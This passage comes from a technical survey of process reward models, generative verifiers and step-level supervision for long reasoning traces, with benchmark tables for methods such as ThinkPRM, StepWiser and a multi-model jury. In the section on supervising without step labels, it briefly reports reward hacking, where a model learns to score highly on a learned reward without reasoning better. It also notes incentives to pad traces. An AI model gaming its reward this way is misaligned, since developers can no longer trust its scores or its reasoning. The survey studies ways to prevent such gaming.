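| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths | 20.4 | 23.2 | 24.2 |

This is the best outside test of ReasonFlux-PRM so far. ReasonFlux-PRM improved on outcome rewards in all six rows, by 1.4 points on average, so the benefit seems real but smaller than the 3.8 and 5.0 points that Zou and colleagues found. But the set-ups differ, and the formula here gives the PRM much less weight. The TRM added another 1.6 points on average and used slightly less compute than ReasonFlux-PRM. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the TRM took 196 GPU-hours, compared with 208 for ReasonFlux-PRM and 176 for outcome rewards alone.

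The TRM can also pick out correct answers, although it was trained only on correct ones. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 44.7% with one sample to 64.0% when the TRM chose among 16. This gain may partly come from rejecting traces that ramble. Cheng and colleagues noticed that incorrect responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones for most of their training run, so a preference for well-organised traces would favour correct answers even if the TRM didn't check the mathematics.

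The TRM's training pairs came from traces of at most 8,192 tokens, about a tenth the length of the average response to a MathArena Apex problem at full effort. A single score also doesn't locate the mistake in a 300-step trace, so a developer who needs to find it would have to use a scorer that examines the steps.

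## Verifiers that reason about the trace before judging it

A generative verifier writes a check that can explain what is wrong with a step, while a discriminative PRM gives only a score. People can read the check, but it may contain mistakes.

### Turning a written check into a score

Much of the current approach comes from Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. They trained a language model to write a check $v$ of a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, then answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes", which also reflects how sure it is. Since any single check may contain a slip, they sample $K$ checks, usually 32, and average the results:

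$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_\theta\big(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v^{(i)}\big)$$

In one of the paper's examples, two streaming services normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution gives the total as 8 dollars instead of 16. A discriminative model scored this solution 0.999, while the average score over written checks was 0.0015. The written checks were less decisive on a solution with an algebra slip in the equation of a line. Their average score was 0.438, so some of them probably missed the error.

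Zhang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter verifier to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. Good written checks for training the verifier were harder to get than good labels, because a guessed yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. The researchers therefore showed a correct reference solution to the model that wrote the checks, but not to the verifier.

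The same method works for single steps. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write ten critiques of each step. If $p$ is the average probability of an error over those critiques, the entropy

$$H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

is highest when $p$ is 0.5 and close to zero when the critiques agree. A program could use it to decide which verdicts need a second look. On 1,152 steps from PRM800K, a right verdict had lower entropy than a wrong one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is useful but modest, and entropy can't reveal a mistake that all ten critiques share. The verdicts themselves were right for about 79% of steps. Since 89% of the steps contained no error, approving everything would have been right more often, although it would have found no errors at all.

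### Why an untrained reasoning model makes a poor judge

Reasoning models already check their own work, so they might be good verifiers without further training. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Process Reward Models That Think* on the two olympiad-level sets in ProcessBench, using QwQ-32B-Preview and three smaller Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

Many checks ended without a usable verdict. Some repeated themselves, as when QwQ kept generating the same question about the numerator and denominator of a function. In others, the model started solving the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution. Changing a few words of the instructions could also shift the F1 score by three or four points.

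The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks were mostly under 3,000 tokens long. Its inaccurate ones were spread more evenly across lengths, except for a sharp cluster at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. Many checks in that cluster had probably hit the output limit before reaching a verdict, so the pattern doesn't mean a long check is bad in itself.

A check can also reach a verdict that its own text doesn't support. In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model expressed doubts about three steps of a geometry argument and called the reasoning rushed, but still accepted the solution.

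### ThinkPRM: training on a thousand checks

Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of these problems with a small amount of training. They had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 checks that were at most 4,096 tokens long and matched the human label on every step. These checks cover about 8,000 step labels. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on them took an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

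The resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, writes a verdict after its discussion of each step. To get a score for the whole solution, a program adds the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes

$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The table shows results on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. Results on the other olympiad-level set were similar.

| Base model | F1 before training | F1 after training | Unusable checks before | Unusable checks after |
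|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

These F1 scores seem to measure only whether the verifier correctly accepts or rejects a whole solution, since random guessing gets 39.1. They aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores, which require finding the first wrong step.

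Khalifa and colleagues also trained a discriminative PRM from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. When the two chose among answers, ThinkPRM led by 8 points (about seven questions) on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points (nine problems) on 200 programming problems. In a search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM led its discriminative counterpart by about 5 points. Each test is small, but ThinkPRM did better in all of them.

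ThinkPRM needed about 1% of the labels, but it also relied on QwQ to write the checks, which the labels only filtered, and on base models that had already learned to reason at length. The step labels still made the verifier better. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered larger sets of checks by final-answer correctness alone, they kept 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 when they used step labels, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse.

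ThinkPRM can also use more compute at test time. Averaging four checks raised the smaller version's search accuracy by more than 5 points. For the 14-billion-parameter version, eight checks were hardly better than four. Another approach is to lengthen a single check with prompts such as "Let's verify again". On 200 olympiad-level problems, ThinkPRM benefited from the extra tokens and finished 15 F1 points above the discriminative PRM, while the untrained judge got worse after 16,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, several separate checks worked about as well as one long check, and sometimes slightly better.

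These results come from short solutions, which averaged 9.5 steps in the training set and about 760 tokens in the two olympiad-level sets. They don't by themselves show that ThinkPRM could check a thinking trace. One reason to doubt it is that once ThinkPRM had judged a step wrong, it became more likely to judge later steps wrong too, which would penalise the correction in a trace that corrects itself. QwQ was also instructed to stop at the first wrong step when generating the training checks, so ThinkPRM had little training on judging the steps after an error.

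### StepWiser: training the judge by reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues built StepWiser, a judge that checks one step per call and ends its analysis with "Positive" or "Negative". They trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the step's rollout-based label and 0 otherwise.

The labels that worked best also take account of whether the step improved the model's chances. If $Q_t$ is the share of successful rollouts after step $t$, the step counts as good when

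$$Q_t + \alpha\,(B_t - B_{t-1}) > 0, \qquad B_t = 1 - (1 - Q_t)^n$$

Here $B_t$ is the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts from that point succeeds. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, $n$ was 4 and $\alpha$ was 0.8. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts succeed before a step but only 1 of 16 succeeds after it. Ordinary hard labeling would still mark the step as good because of that one success. Under the new rule, $B$ falls from 0.94 to 0.23, the total is about −0.51, and the step is labeled bad.

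With these labels, StepWiser scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a discriminative judge trained with supervision on the same kind of labels scored 39.7. Taking the majority verdict of eight judgements raised StepWiser's score to 64.1. Xiong and colleagues also separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of written reasoning, using labels based on the ratio of success rates.

| Judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
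|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Written reasoning added 12.6 points for the larger judge but only 1.9 for the smaller one. *Aletheia* (2026) also found that thinking before the verdict helped larger code verifiers more than smaller ones.

Training StepWiser's small judge on a fixed set of selected checks, much as Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM, gave a score of only 23.1. The score was probably low because StepWiser started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, whereas ThinkPRM started from a reasoning model that could already check its work.

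During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter judge learned to approve most steps when the training data had more good steps than bad ones, and its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Good steps probably outnumber bad ones in most long traces, so a developer would have to correct for the imbalance. Early runs also stalled after about 200 training steps because the four judgements of each reasoning step had become identical, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. Xiong and colleagues had to loosen a limit in the algorithm to keep the judgements varied.

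StepWiser's practical gains were much smaller than its 22-point lead on ProcessBench. In the step-by-step search described earlier, it scored 79.0% on MATH, only 2.1 points above the best discriminative judge. When used to select training data, StepWiser produced a model that averaged 63.0% across two test sets, compared with 61.9% for the discriminative judge and 60.9% for selection by final answer alone. A verifier can also score high on ProcessBench without written reasoning, as the discriminative Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does with a score above 70.

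StepWiser's training prompts could hold at most 3,096 tokens, including all the earlier reasoning. That is enough for solutions of about 700 tokens, but most of a long trace wouldn't fit.

### Reasoning Jury: pooling several judges

*Reasoning Jury*, a system Wang and colleagues presented in August 2026, uses existing models without training them. Several models, or several runs of one model, act as jurors. Each juror reads the problem, the trace with numbered steps, and the final response, then lists defects without seeing the other jurors' work. For each defect, the juror must name the steps involved, explain the mistake, quote the trace as evidence, and rate the defect as neutral, minor, major or fatal. Jurors must drop any criticism vague enough to fit a different problem.

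In one example, an olympiad solution contained the claim that every root of a polynomial, apart from 1, had an absolute value below 1. A juror traced the claim to step 3 and gave a counterexample in which the polynomial factors as $(r-1)(r+2)$ and so has −2 as a root. It rated the error fatal because the rest of the argument depended on the claim.

The system can then combine the lists by consolidation or deliberation. In consolidation, one more model audits the trace, treating the jurors' findings as unverified leads. In deliberation, a moderator decides which juror speaks next and which disagreement to address, until a full round brings no new arguments. The final list contains defects that a majority endorsed or that nobody contested. The moderator sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace, which is meant to stop it from becoming an extra juror with control over the debate.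 Wang and colleagues didn't test a moderator that could see the trace, so we don't know whether hiding it matters.

Their main test was *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems. Humans labeled every step, and any step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. The measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps the judge flags and the share of correct steps it accepts.

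| Judge | Balanced F1 | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 56.5% |
| One gpt-oss-120b, range of three runs | 67.3–69.3 | 52.3–55.3% |
| Three gpt-oss-120b, majority vote on each step | 67.4 | 52.4% |
| Three gpt-oss-120b, every step that any of them flags | 80.2 | 74.1% |
| Three gpt-oss-120b, consolidation | 80.3 | not given |
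| Three gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 82.3 | 78.6% |

Three runs of an open model from OpenAI therefore beat Opus 4.6 by well over the margin of error and trailed GPT-5.4 by less than that margin. Wang and colleagues note that the strongest PRMs score between 35 and 60 on this benchmark.

Nearly all of the gain comes from pooling several runs. A single gpt-oss run misses almost half of the wrong steps, but different runs miss different ones. A majority vote loses this advantage because jurors seldom cite exactly the same step. Accepting every flag gives 80.2, almost the same as consolidation, and deliberation adds about two points more. Deliberation also produces a single list without duplicates, which may be useful, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

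A jury of five leading models, including GPT-5.4, scored 84.4, hardly more than GPT-5.4 alone. The quality of the jurors mattered more than their variety, since three runs of the smaller Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5.

Checking all 200 solutions cost $79.13 with Opus. The jury cost $6.50 with consolidation (8% as much) and $12.35 with deliberation (16%). These savings come entirely from lower prices per token, since the jury used 3.4 times as many tokens as Opus with consolidation and 7.6 times as many with deliberation. Wang and colleagues omit the most important comparison, the cost of GPT-5.4, which did at least as well in a single call.

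Hard2Verify solutions are also much more like final responses than thinking traces. They average about nine steps and 2,000 tokens, and about 42% of their steps are wrong. Accepting every juror's flags makes sense when errors are that common, but if errors are rare, the extra false alarms can easily outnumber the extra errors found.

### How the jury does on thinking traces

DeltaBench, the set of labelled thinking traces described earlier, is a better test. Wang and colleagues used 1,226 of its traces and scored each section as defective or not.

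| Judge | Balanced F1 | F1 under DeltaBench's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| One gpt-oss-120b, range of three runs | 53.3–55.7 | 37.9–39.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4 | 43.4 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 61.5 | 47.9 |
| Three gpt-oss-120b, every flagged section | 61.7 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8 | 47.2 |

The ranking is similar to that on Hard2Verify, but the scores are far lower. Flipping a coin for each section would give a balanced F1 of about 50. The deliberating jury found 64% of the defective sections, but it also flagged about 40% of the sound ones. Since only about 11% of sections were defective, just 17% of the sections it flagged were defective.

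Length may explain part of the drop, but the labels differ too. DeltaBench also counts useless sections as defective, even if they contain no error, while the jurors' instructions mostly concern mistakes. Jurors are also instructed to flag every step that builds on an error. With all traces pooled, the jury's F1 is 26.6 when every flag counts and 45.2 under DeltaBench's own rules, which ignore flags after the last annotated section. This suggests that many of the false alarms came late in the traces, where jurors were flagging steps that built on an earlier error.

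Wang and colleagues also ran a jury on longer traces that had no human step labels. Nemotron 3 Super attempted each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems 64 times, with traces averaging 13,025 tokens and about 154 steps. A jury of four other open models flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers (97%) and 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%). Traces with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects, compared with 0.17 for traces with right answers.

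This shows that the jury can usually tell when an answer is wrong, but not that it can find the faulty step. A juror that can solve an AIME problem can recognise a wrong answer without following the trace. Some traces also broke off before reaching an answer, which is easy to notice.

A trace can reach the right answer despite a mistake, so flags on traces with right answers aren't necessarily false alarms. In one trace, the model claimed that a set with a certain property couldn't contain consecutive numbers, then corrected the claim in the next step. The jury flagged the claim as a minor defect and noted the correction. A written verdict can record both the error and its repair, which a single probability can't. *ExComm* (2026) asks its critic to identify the step where each error occurs and the step, if any, where the model fixes it. However, that critic gets a correct reference solution,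 which a verifier usually won't have.

### Using the verdict for a second attempt

Wang and colleagues tested whether a detailed diagnosis helps the model do better by having Nemotron retry all 877 flagged traces under two conditions. In the first, it saw only the numbers of the flagged steps. In the second, it also saw the jury's explanation and severity rating for each defect.

| | Step numbers only | With explanation and severity |
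|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 877 retries | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected, of 372 | 146 | 181 |
| Right answers spoiled, of 505 | 27 | 18 |
| Accuracy over all 1,920 traces | 86.2% | 88.5% |

Before the retry, 57.6% of the flagged traces had correct answers. A second attempt without feedback would probably have produced some of the improvement, but no condition tested this. The 5-point difference between the two kinds of feedback is more reliable. Averaged by problem, it was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 6.1. Some explanations contained the corrected value, which may account for part of the benefit.

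*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a simple rule for when such retries are worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of flagged traces that really have wrong answers, $R$ the rate at which a retry repairs a wrong answer, and $D$ the rate at which it spoils a right one. The expected gain per retry is $pR - (1-p)D$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{D}{R + D}$$

With full feedback in the jury experiment, $R$ was 48.7% and $D$ was 3.6%, so $p$ only had to exceed about 7%. It was 42%. A verifier that raises many false alarms can therefore still be useful for retries, as long as the model seldom abandons a right answer. The same false alarms would do more harm if a developer used the flags as step rewards, because training would discourage good steps.

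### One call for the whole trace, or one for each part

ThinkPRM and the jurors read a whole solution in one call, while StepWiser makes a separate call for each step. These studies don't compare the two approaches on long traces, but they give some idea of the trade-off.

Separate calls let the verifier concentrate on one claim at a time, and an early misjudgement can't affect later verdicts because the later calls don't include it. Asking for too many verdicts at once can also hurt performance. When Khalifa and colleagues tested the untrained QwQ on OlympiadBench, its F1 was 40.1 when told to label every step in a single call and 65.4 when told to look for the first wrong step instead. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the difference was only about 4 points.

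The main weakness of judging one part at a time is that a trace can fail without containing a false statement. *Detection Is Not Enough* tested a detector that checks each arithmetic claim in a trace, and found that 67% of failed traces had no false equation. The detector flagged traces in which the model had chosen a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct traces. Giving each call the earlier reasoning, as StepWiser does, should help, but then each call has to read more of the trace than the one before.

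Output length limits how closely a single call can check a long trace. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss wrote an average of about 11,600 tokens per call in the consolidating jury, or roughly 1,250 for each step of the solution. Spread over a 154-step trace, the same output would leave about 75 tokens per step, less than the steps themselves contain. Keeping 1,250 tokens per step would take about 192,000 tokens, nearly 15 times the length of the trace. Problems already appear at much shorter lengths. Opus 4.6 returned nothing for the ten longest DeltaBench traces, even with a limit of 24,000 output tokens and several retries.

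A check that long is itself a thinking trace, with the same false starts and the same risk of losing track of an early fact. The untrained judge's decline after 16,000 tokens suggests that such long checks may be unreliable. ThinkPRM avoided that decline, but its long checks were repeated readings of a short solution, which is easier than reading a long trace once.

One way to limit the problem is to keep the verifier's findings and discard the reasoning behind them. The jury already does this between its two stages, where jurors pass on only a short list of defects. For a very long trace, a program could have the verifier check one chunk at a time, with a running list of facts from earlier chunks, and save only the defects it finds. A final call could then review those defects alongside the passages they cite and determine which defects the model later corrected. Each call would stay short,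 but the final call would also miss any error that the chunk-level checks missed.

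## Supervising long reasoning without step labels

Checking a long trace piece by piece takes a lot of machinery, and some developers have decided that step scoring isn't worth it. DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave three reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises in its account of the project:

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
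- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model learns to get high scores without reasoning better. Developers then have to keep retraining the PRM.

DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models in general during R1's large-scale reasoning training, because it found that they may be vulnerable to reward hacking. This is much less of a concern in best-of-N, where the reasoning model doesn't learn to exploit the scorer.

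A year later, Yang, Bai and colleagues wrote in *InT* (January 2026) that how to train PRMs over long traces was still an open question. They note that the Qwen2.5-Math PRMs relied on about three million rollouts, plus complex filtering. They also object that even an accurate score for a bad step doesn't show the model what to write instead.

DeepSeek's first two reasons still describe real difficulties, but "inevitably" now looks too strong. Cheng and colleagues largely prevented reward hacking by replacing the sum of step rewards with the minimum and adding some answer checks. DeepSeek itself has returned to learned judges. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier for mathematical proofs, added a second check that the flaws the verifier reports are real, and used the verifier to train a proof-writing model. It improves the verifier and the proof-writing model in turn, so it now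 accepts the kind of retraining that it once counted against PRMs. But this verifier judges proofs, which are much tidier than thinking traces, so the question from *InT* remains open.

### A value at every token

A value model estimates value, which is one of the three meanings of a label described earlier. It can do this at any token, so it doesn't need a definition of a step.

To train a process reward model without step labels, a program takes part of a trace, has a language model finish it, and checks the answer. Every token in the continuation then gets the same label, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is valid because the text after any token is itself a rollout from that token. A 10,000-token continuation therefore gives 10,000 training examples, though they carry far less information than 10,000 separate rollouts because they share one result. Although each label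 is 0 or 1, the model can predict values in between. If 30 of 100 similar points lead to a correct answer, the prediction that minimises the training loss is 0.3.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used three labels: correct, incorrect, and incomplete, for a trace that hits the length limit. If $y$ is the partial trace, $z$ is its continuation and $\kappa$ is the label, training minimises

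$$-\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{h=0}^{|z|-1}\log f_\theta(\kappa \mid x, y, z_1, \ldots, z_h)$$

The value at a token is the probability that the model gives to "correct".

They started with 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program couldn't check reliably, which left about 50,000. For each problem, they sampled 14 traces from four distilled versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They cut each trace at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write one continuation from each, giving 56 continuations per problem. They dropped the roughly 10% of problems on which all 56 failed, which left 2.5 million continuations for 45,000 problems.

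Four rollouts per trace is very few compared with the 1,600 in the earlier 200-step example.

Wang and colleagues say they wanted more of the cuts to fall early in the trace, where the outcome is harder to predict. But either that description or their printed formula must be wrong, because the formula makes the chance of a cut proportional to the square root of its position, which would put about 65% of cuts in the second half.

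The value model is the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model with its output layer replaced by a small network that predicts the three labels. Training took 24 hours on 128 H100 GPUs, not counting data generation.

### Searching in blocks of 4,096 tokens

The value model guides a search. With a budget of 256 traces, for example, the program keeps 128 partial traces and has the generator write two alternative continuations of each, up to 4,096 tokens long. The value model scores every partial trace at the end of its new block, and the program keeps the better half. Traces can have at most 16,384 tokens, so there are at most four rounds. The program then chooses the answer by a vote over the finished traces, weighted by each trace's final value. With large budgets, it runs several separate searches so that the surviving traces don't all follow the same idea.

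Wang and colleagues tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on AIME 2024, and blocks of 4,096 worked best at all three budgets they tested. Smaller blocks probably did worse because two 16-token continuations rarely differ much in their real chance of success, so the choice between them would depend mostly on the value model's errors.

The table shows average accuracy on 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two school competitions, AIME and HMMT. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model generated the traces, with a budget of 256 traces per problem. An unweighted majority vote scored 39.7%.

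| Scorer | Weighted vote only | Search and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Outcome reward model, 1.5B, trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

(The abstract gives the 45.7% for a budget of 64, but the results table gives it for 256.)

The full method beat majority voting by 6 points, or about seven problems. The lead was between 7.0 and 8.5 points on three of the four sets but only 1 point on AIME 2024, even though Wang and colleagues had used that set to choose the block size and the version of the value model. Choosing blocks at random, with the same weighted vote at the end, did worse than choosing them with the value model, so the model's scores helped during the search as well as in the vote.

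The PRMs hardly improved on a plain vote. Wang and colleagues think the traces were too different from the PRMs' training data. The Qwen PRM's 4,096-token window probably also hurt its performance, since the generator's traces averaged 12,793 tokens.

These comparisons use equal numbers of generated traces but not equal compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that the value model adds only 0.024% to the generator's compute, but they count only the four tokens at which the program uses a score. The value model has to process the whole trace to produce those scores. By the $2PT$ estimate used earlier, a 1.5-billion-parameter value model needs about as much compute to process a trace as a generator of the same size needs to generate it. A majority vote with the same total compute could therefore use about 512 traces. Doubling an already large vote usually adds little, so the value model probably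 still does better. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the extra compute would be about 11%.

The lead also shrank with stronger generators, from 5.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model to 1.4 for the 14-billion-parameter one, although these runs also had smaller budgets. Search lowered the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 67.0% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's traces were too different from those in the training data.

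The values are also specific to the 1.5-billion-parameter model that generated the rollouts, so developers would need to collect new rollouts as their generators improve. Wang and colleagues consider this manageable because their data collection is simple, but rollouts from a frontier model with 80,000-token traces would use far more compute than theirs did.

Some of the gain may also come from choosing traces that finish within the length limit. Up to half of the small generator's attempts reached the limit of 16,384 tokens, often without an answer, and the value model learns to give such attempts a low value. With search, the average response was 12% shorter.

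A value model also can't show what is wrong with a trace. In one example, a trace with a misreading of the problem near the start still had a value of 0.337, while the alternative that the search kept had 0.999. The low value is enough to choose between the two, but it doesn't identify the misreading.

### Rewarding a rise in the answer's probability

Two 2026 papers get a reward for each segment without rollouts or a separate scorer. After each segment, a program measures how likely the reasoning model would be to write the known correct answer at that point. With $a^*$ as the correct answer and $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ as the segments so far, the measure is the average log probability per answer token:

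$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p_\theta(a^* \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_k)$$

The reward is the amount by which this exceeds the previous best, including the starting value $\ell_0$, for which the model has seen only the problem:

$$g_k = \max\Big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)$$

Here is how it would work on the rectangle passage, where the correct answer is 7. The probabilities are invented.

| Text so far | Probability of "7" | $\ell_k$ | Previous best | Reward |
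|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.20 | −1.61 | – | – |
| Segment 1: a + b = 20 and ab = 21 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Segment 2: t² − 20t + 21 = 0 | 0.05 | −3.00 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Segment 3: a + b should be 10 | 0.60 | −0.51 | −1.61 | 1.10 |
| Segment 4: t = 3 or 7, so the answer is 7 | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.51 | 0.49 |

The false equation receives no reward and the correction receives the largest, though nobody labelled either. If the program rewarded every rise, the correction would receive 2.48, more than half of it for undoing the damage from the first two segments.

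Li and colleagues use these rewards to shorten traces, which they divide using a budget of about 350 tokens per segment and a maximum of 25 segments. A response longer than the median correct response in its group incurs a penalty proportional to the excess. The segments that contribute least to the answer's probability receive most of that penalty. The segment rewards and penalties apply only when the final answer is correct.

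The method also cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average output from 8,283 tokens to 4,072, while accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%. Li and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Step rewards only | 45.4% | 4,004 |
| Outcome reward with a length penalty | 48.6% | 4,251 |
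| Outcome and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Outcome and step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Full method | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Step rewards clearly helped when combined with outcome rewards, but on their own they made the model worse than it was before training. Segment size also affected accuracy on MATH, which was 83.6% with 150-token segments and 86.5% with 350-token segments. Li and colleagues think very short segments distort the estimates of which text is important.

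In *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards*, Wang and colleagues combined the same kind of reward with an outcome reward, a format reward and fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat one trained with GRPO on only the outcome and format rewards by 2.2 to 11.0 points across all eight datasets. When they trained on a broad collection of text problems and tested on other benchmarks, the lead was 1.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 2.7 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run. The likelihood measurements added only about 7% to training time, but responses for the 3-billion-parameter model had at most 2,048 tokens.

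It isn't clear that these gains come from giving credit to the right steps. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* gives every reasoning token in a response the same advantage, based on the total of the response's step rewards. A version that varied credit across steps averaged 64.4% on the text benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the matching version with uniform credit. Scoring intermediate points still seems to help, because rewarding only the answer's probability after the whole trace gave 60.5%, compared with 63.0% for the best-so-far rule with no outcome reward.

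The method needs the correct answer, so it can only be used in training. A longer trace also has more chances to set a new best by luck, so the rule doesn't fully remove the incentive to pad.

### InT: replacing the first wrong step

*InT*, short for intervention training, takes on the objection that a score doesn't supply a better step. Yang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct as follows:

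1. The model attempts a problem and gets the wrong answer.
2. The same model reads its attempt beside a reference solution, checks each step and identifies the first mistake.
3. It writes a single replacement step, usually under 200 tokens long. A program discards replacements that contain the final answer.
4. The model continues 32 times from the text before the mistake plus the replacement. The program keeps the replacement if at least one continuation succeeds.
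5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the original text up to the mistake, followed by the replacement.
6. Ordinary reinforcement learning with outcome rewards follows.

For the approach to work, comparing an attempt with a known solution must be much easier than solving the problem. It also suits long attempts, because more than 60% of first mistakes came after the 50th step and most of the text before them is worth keeping.

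Yang and colleagues tested the replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row.

| Where the model continues from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the original mistake | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the mistake | 0.073% | 31 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

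The first two rows are almost the same, so going back to before the mistake barely helped. This supports their objection to PRMs, at least on problems this hard. A perfect PRM could have flagged the bad step, but the model would almost never have found a better one by trying again.

The final training set had replacements for 1,076 problems. Fine-tuning stops at the replacement because, in a smaller test, training on a successful continuation as well nearly halved the number of problems the model could solve. Yang and colleagues think that copying whole solutions leaves less room for exploration during reinforcement learning.

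The next table shows results after reinforcement learning. The first two benchmarks measure accuracy with one attempt, and the other two measure how often at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT Nov 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 32.0 |
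| Fine-tuning on reference solutions first | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 21.2 |
| *InT* first | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 34.9 |

*InT* improved on reinforcement learning alone by an average of 3.0 points. Yang and colleagues report 5.5 points, but their average includes accuracy on the training problems. The 14-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench in their abstract is over the untrained model. The gain over reinforcement learning alone is 2.2 points, on a test of 40 problems. The evidence on how to use reference solutions is much clearer. Using them to write short corrections in the model's own style helped, whereas fine-tuning on them directly left the model worse than before.

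*InT* needs a full reference solution for every training problem, and Yang and colleagues had Gemini write the missing ones. A PRM needs labels for training, but it can then judge new problems without a reference solution. *InT* also produces no scorer, so it can't choose among answers or stop a bad trace. Yang and colleagues didn't compare *InT* with a PRM because they knew of no high-quality one for Qwen3 models.

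### A right answer from an invalid argument

All of these methods depend on final answers, which raises the question of how they treat a trace that reaches the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the problem is to add up the first 50 odd numbers. The trace computes the sums of the first one, two, three and four odd numbers, which are 1, 4, 9 and 16, then concludes that the pattern must continue and answers 50² = 2,500. The answer is right, but four examples don't prove the pattern.

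| Method | Treatment of the unsupported claim |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Full reward, like the rest of the trace |
| Value model | A high value, since the trace is about to reach the right answer |
| Answer-probability reward | Probably the largest reward in the trace |
| *InT* | None, because it examines only failed attempts |
| PRM trained on validity labels | A low score, if the PRM works |

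A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels would also give the claim a high score, so the relevant difference is whether a method rewards a step's value or its validity, not whether it uses a PRM. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* acknowledges that an invalid step can earn credit if it makes the answer more likely.

Such traces may be uncommon, since *The Answer Is Not the Argument* found only two. But training that rewards only answers could make them more common, and two 2026 papers found that this training can damage written reasoning.

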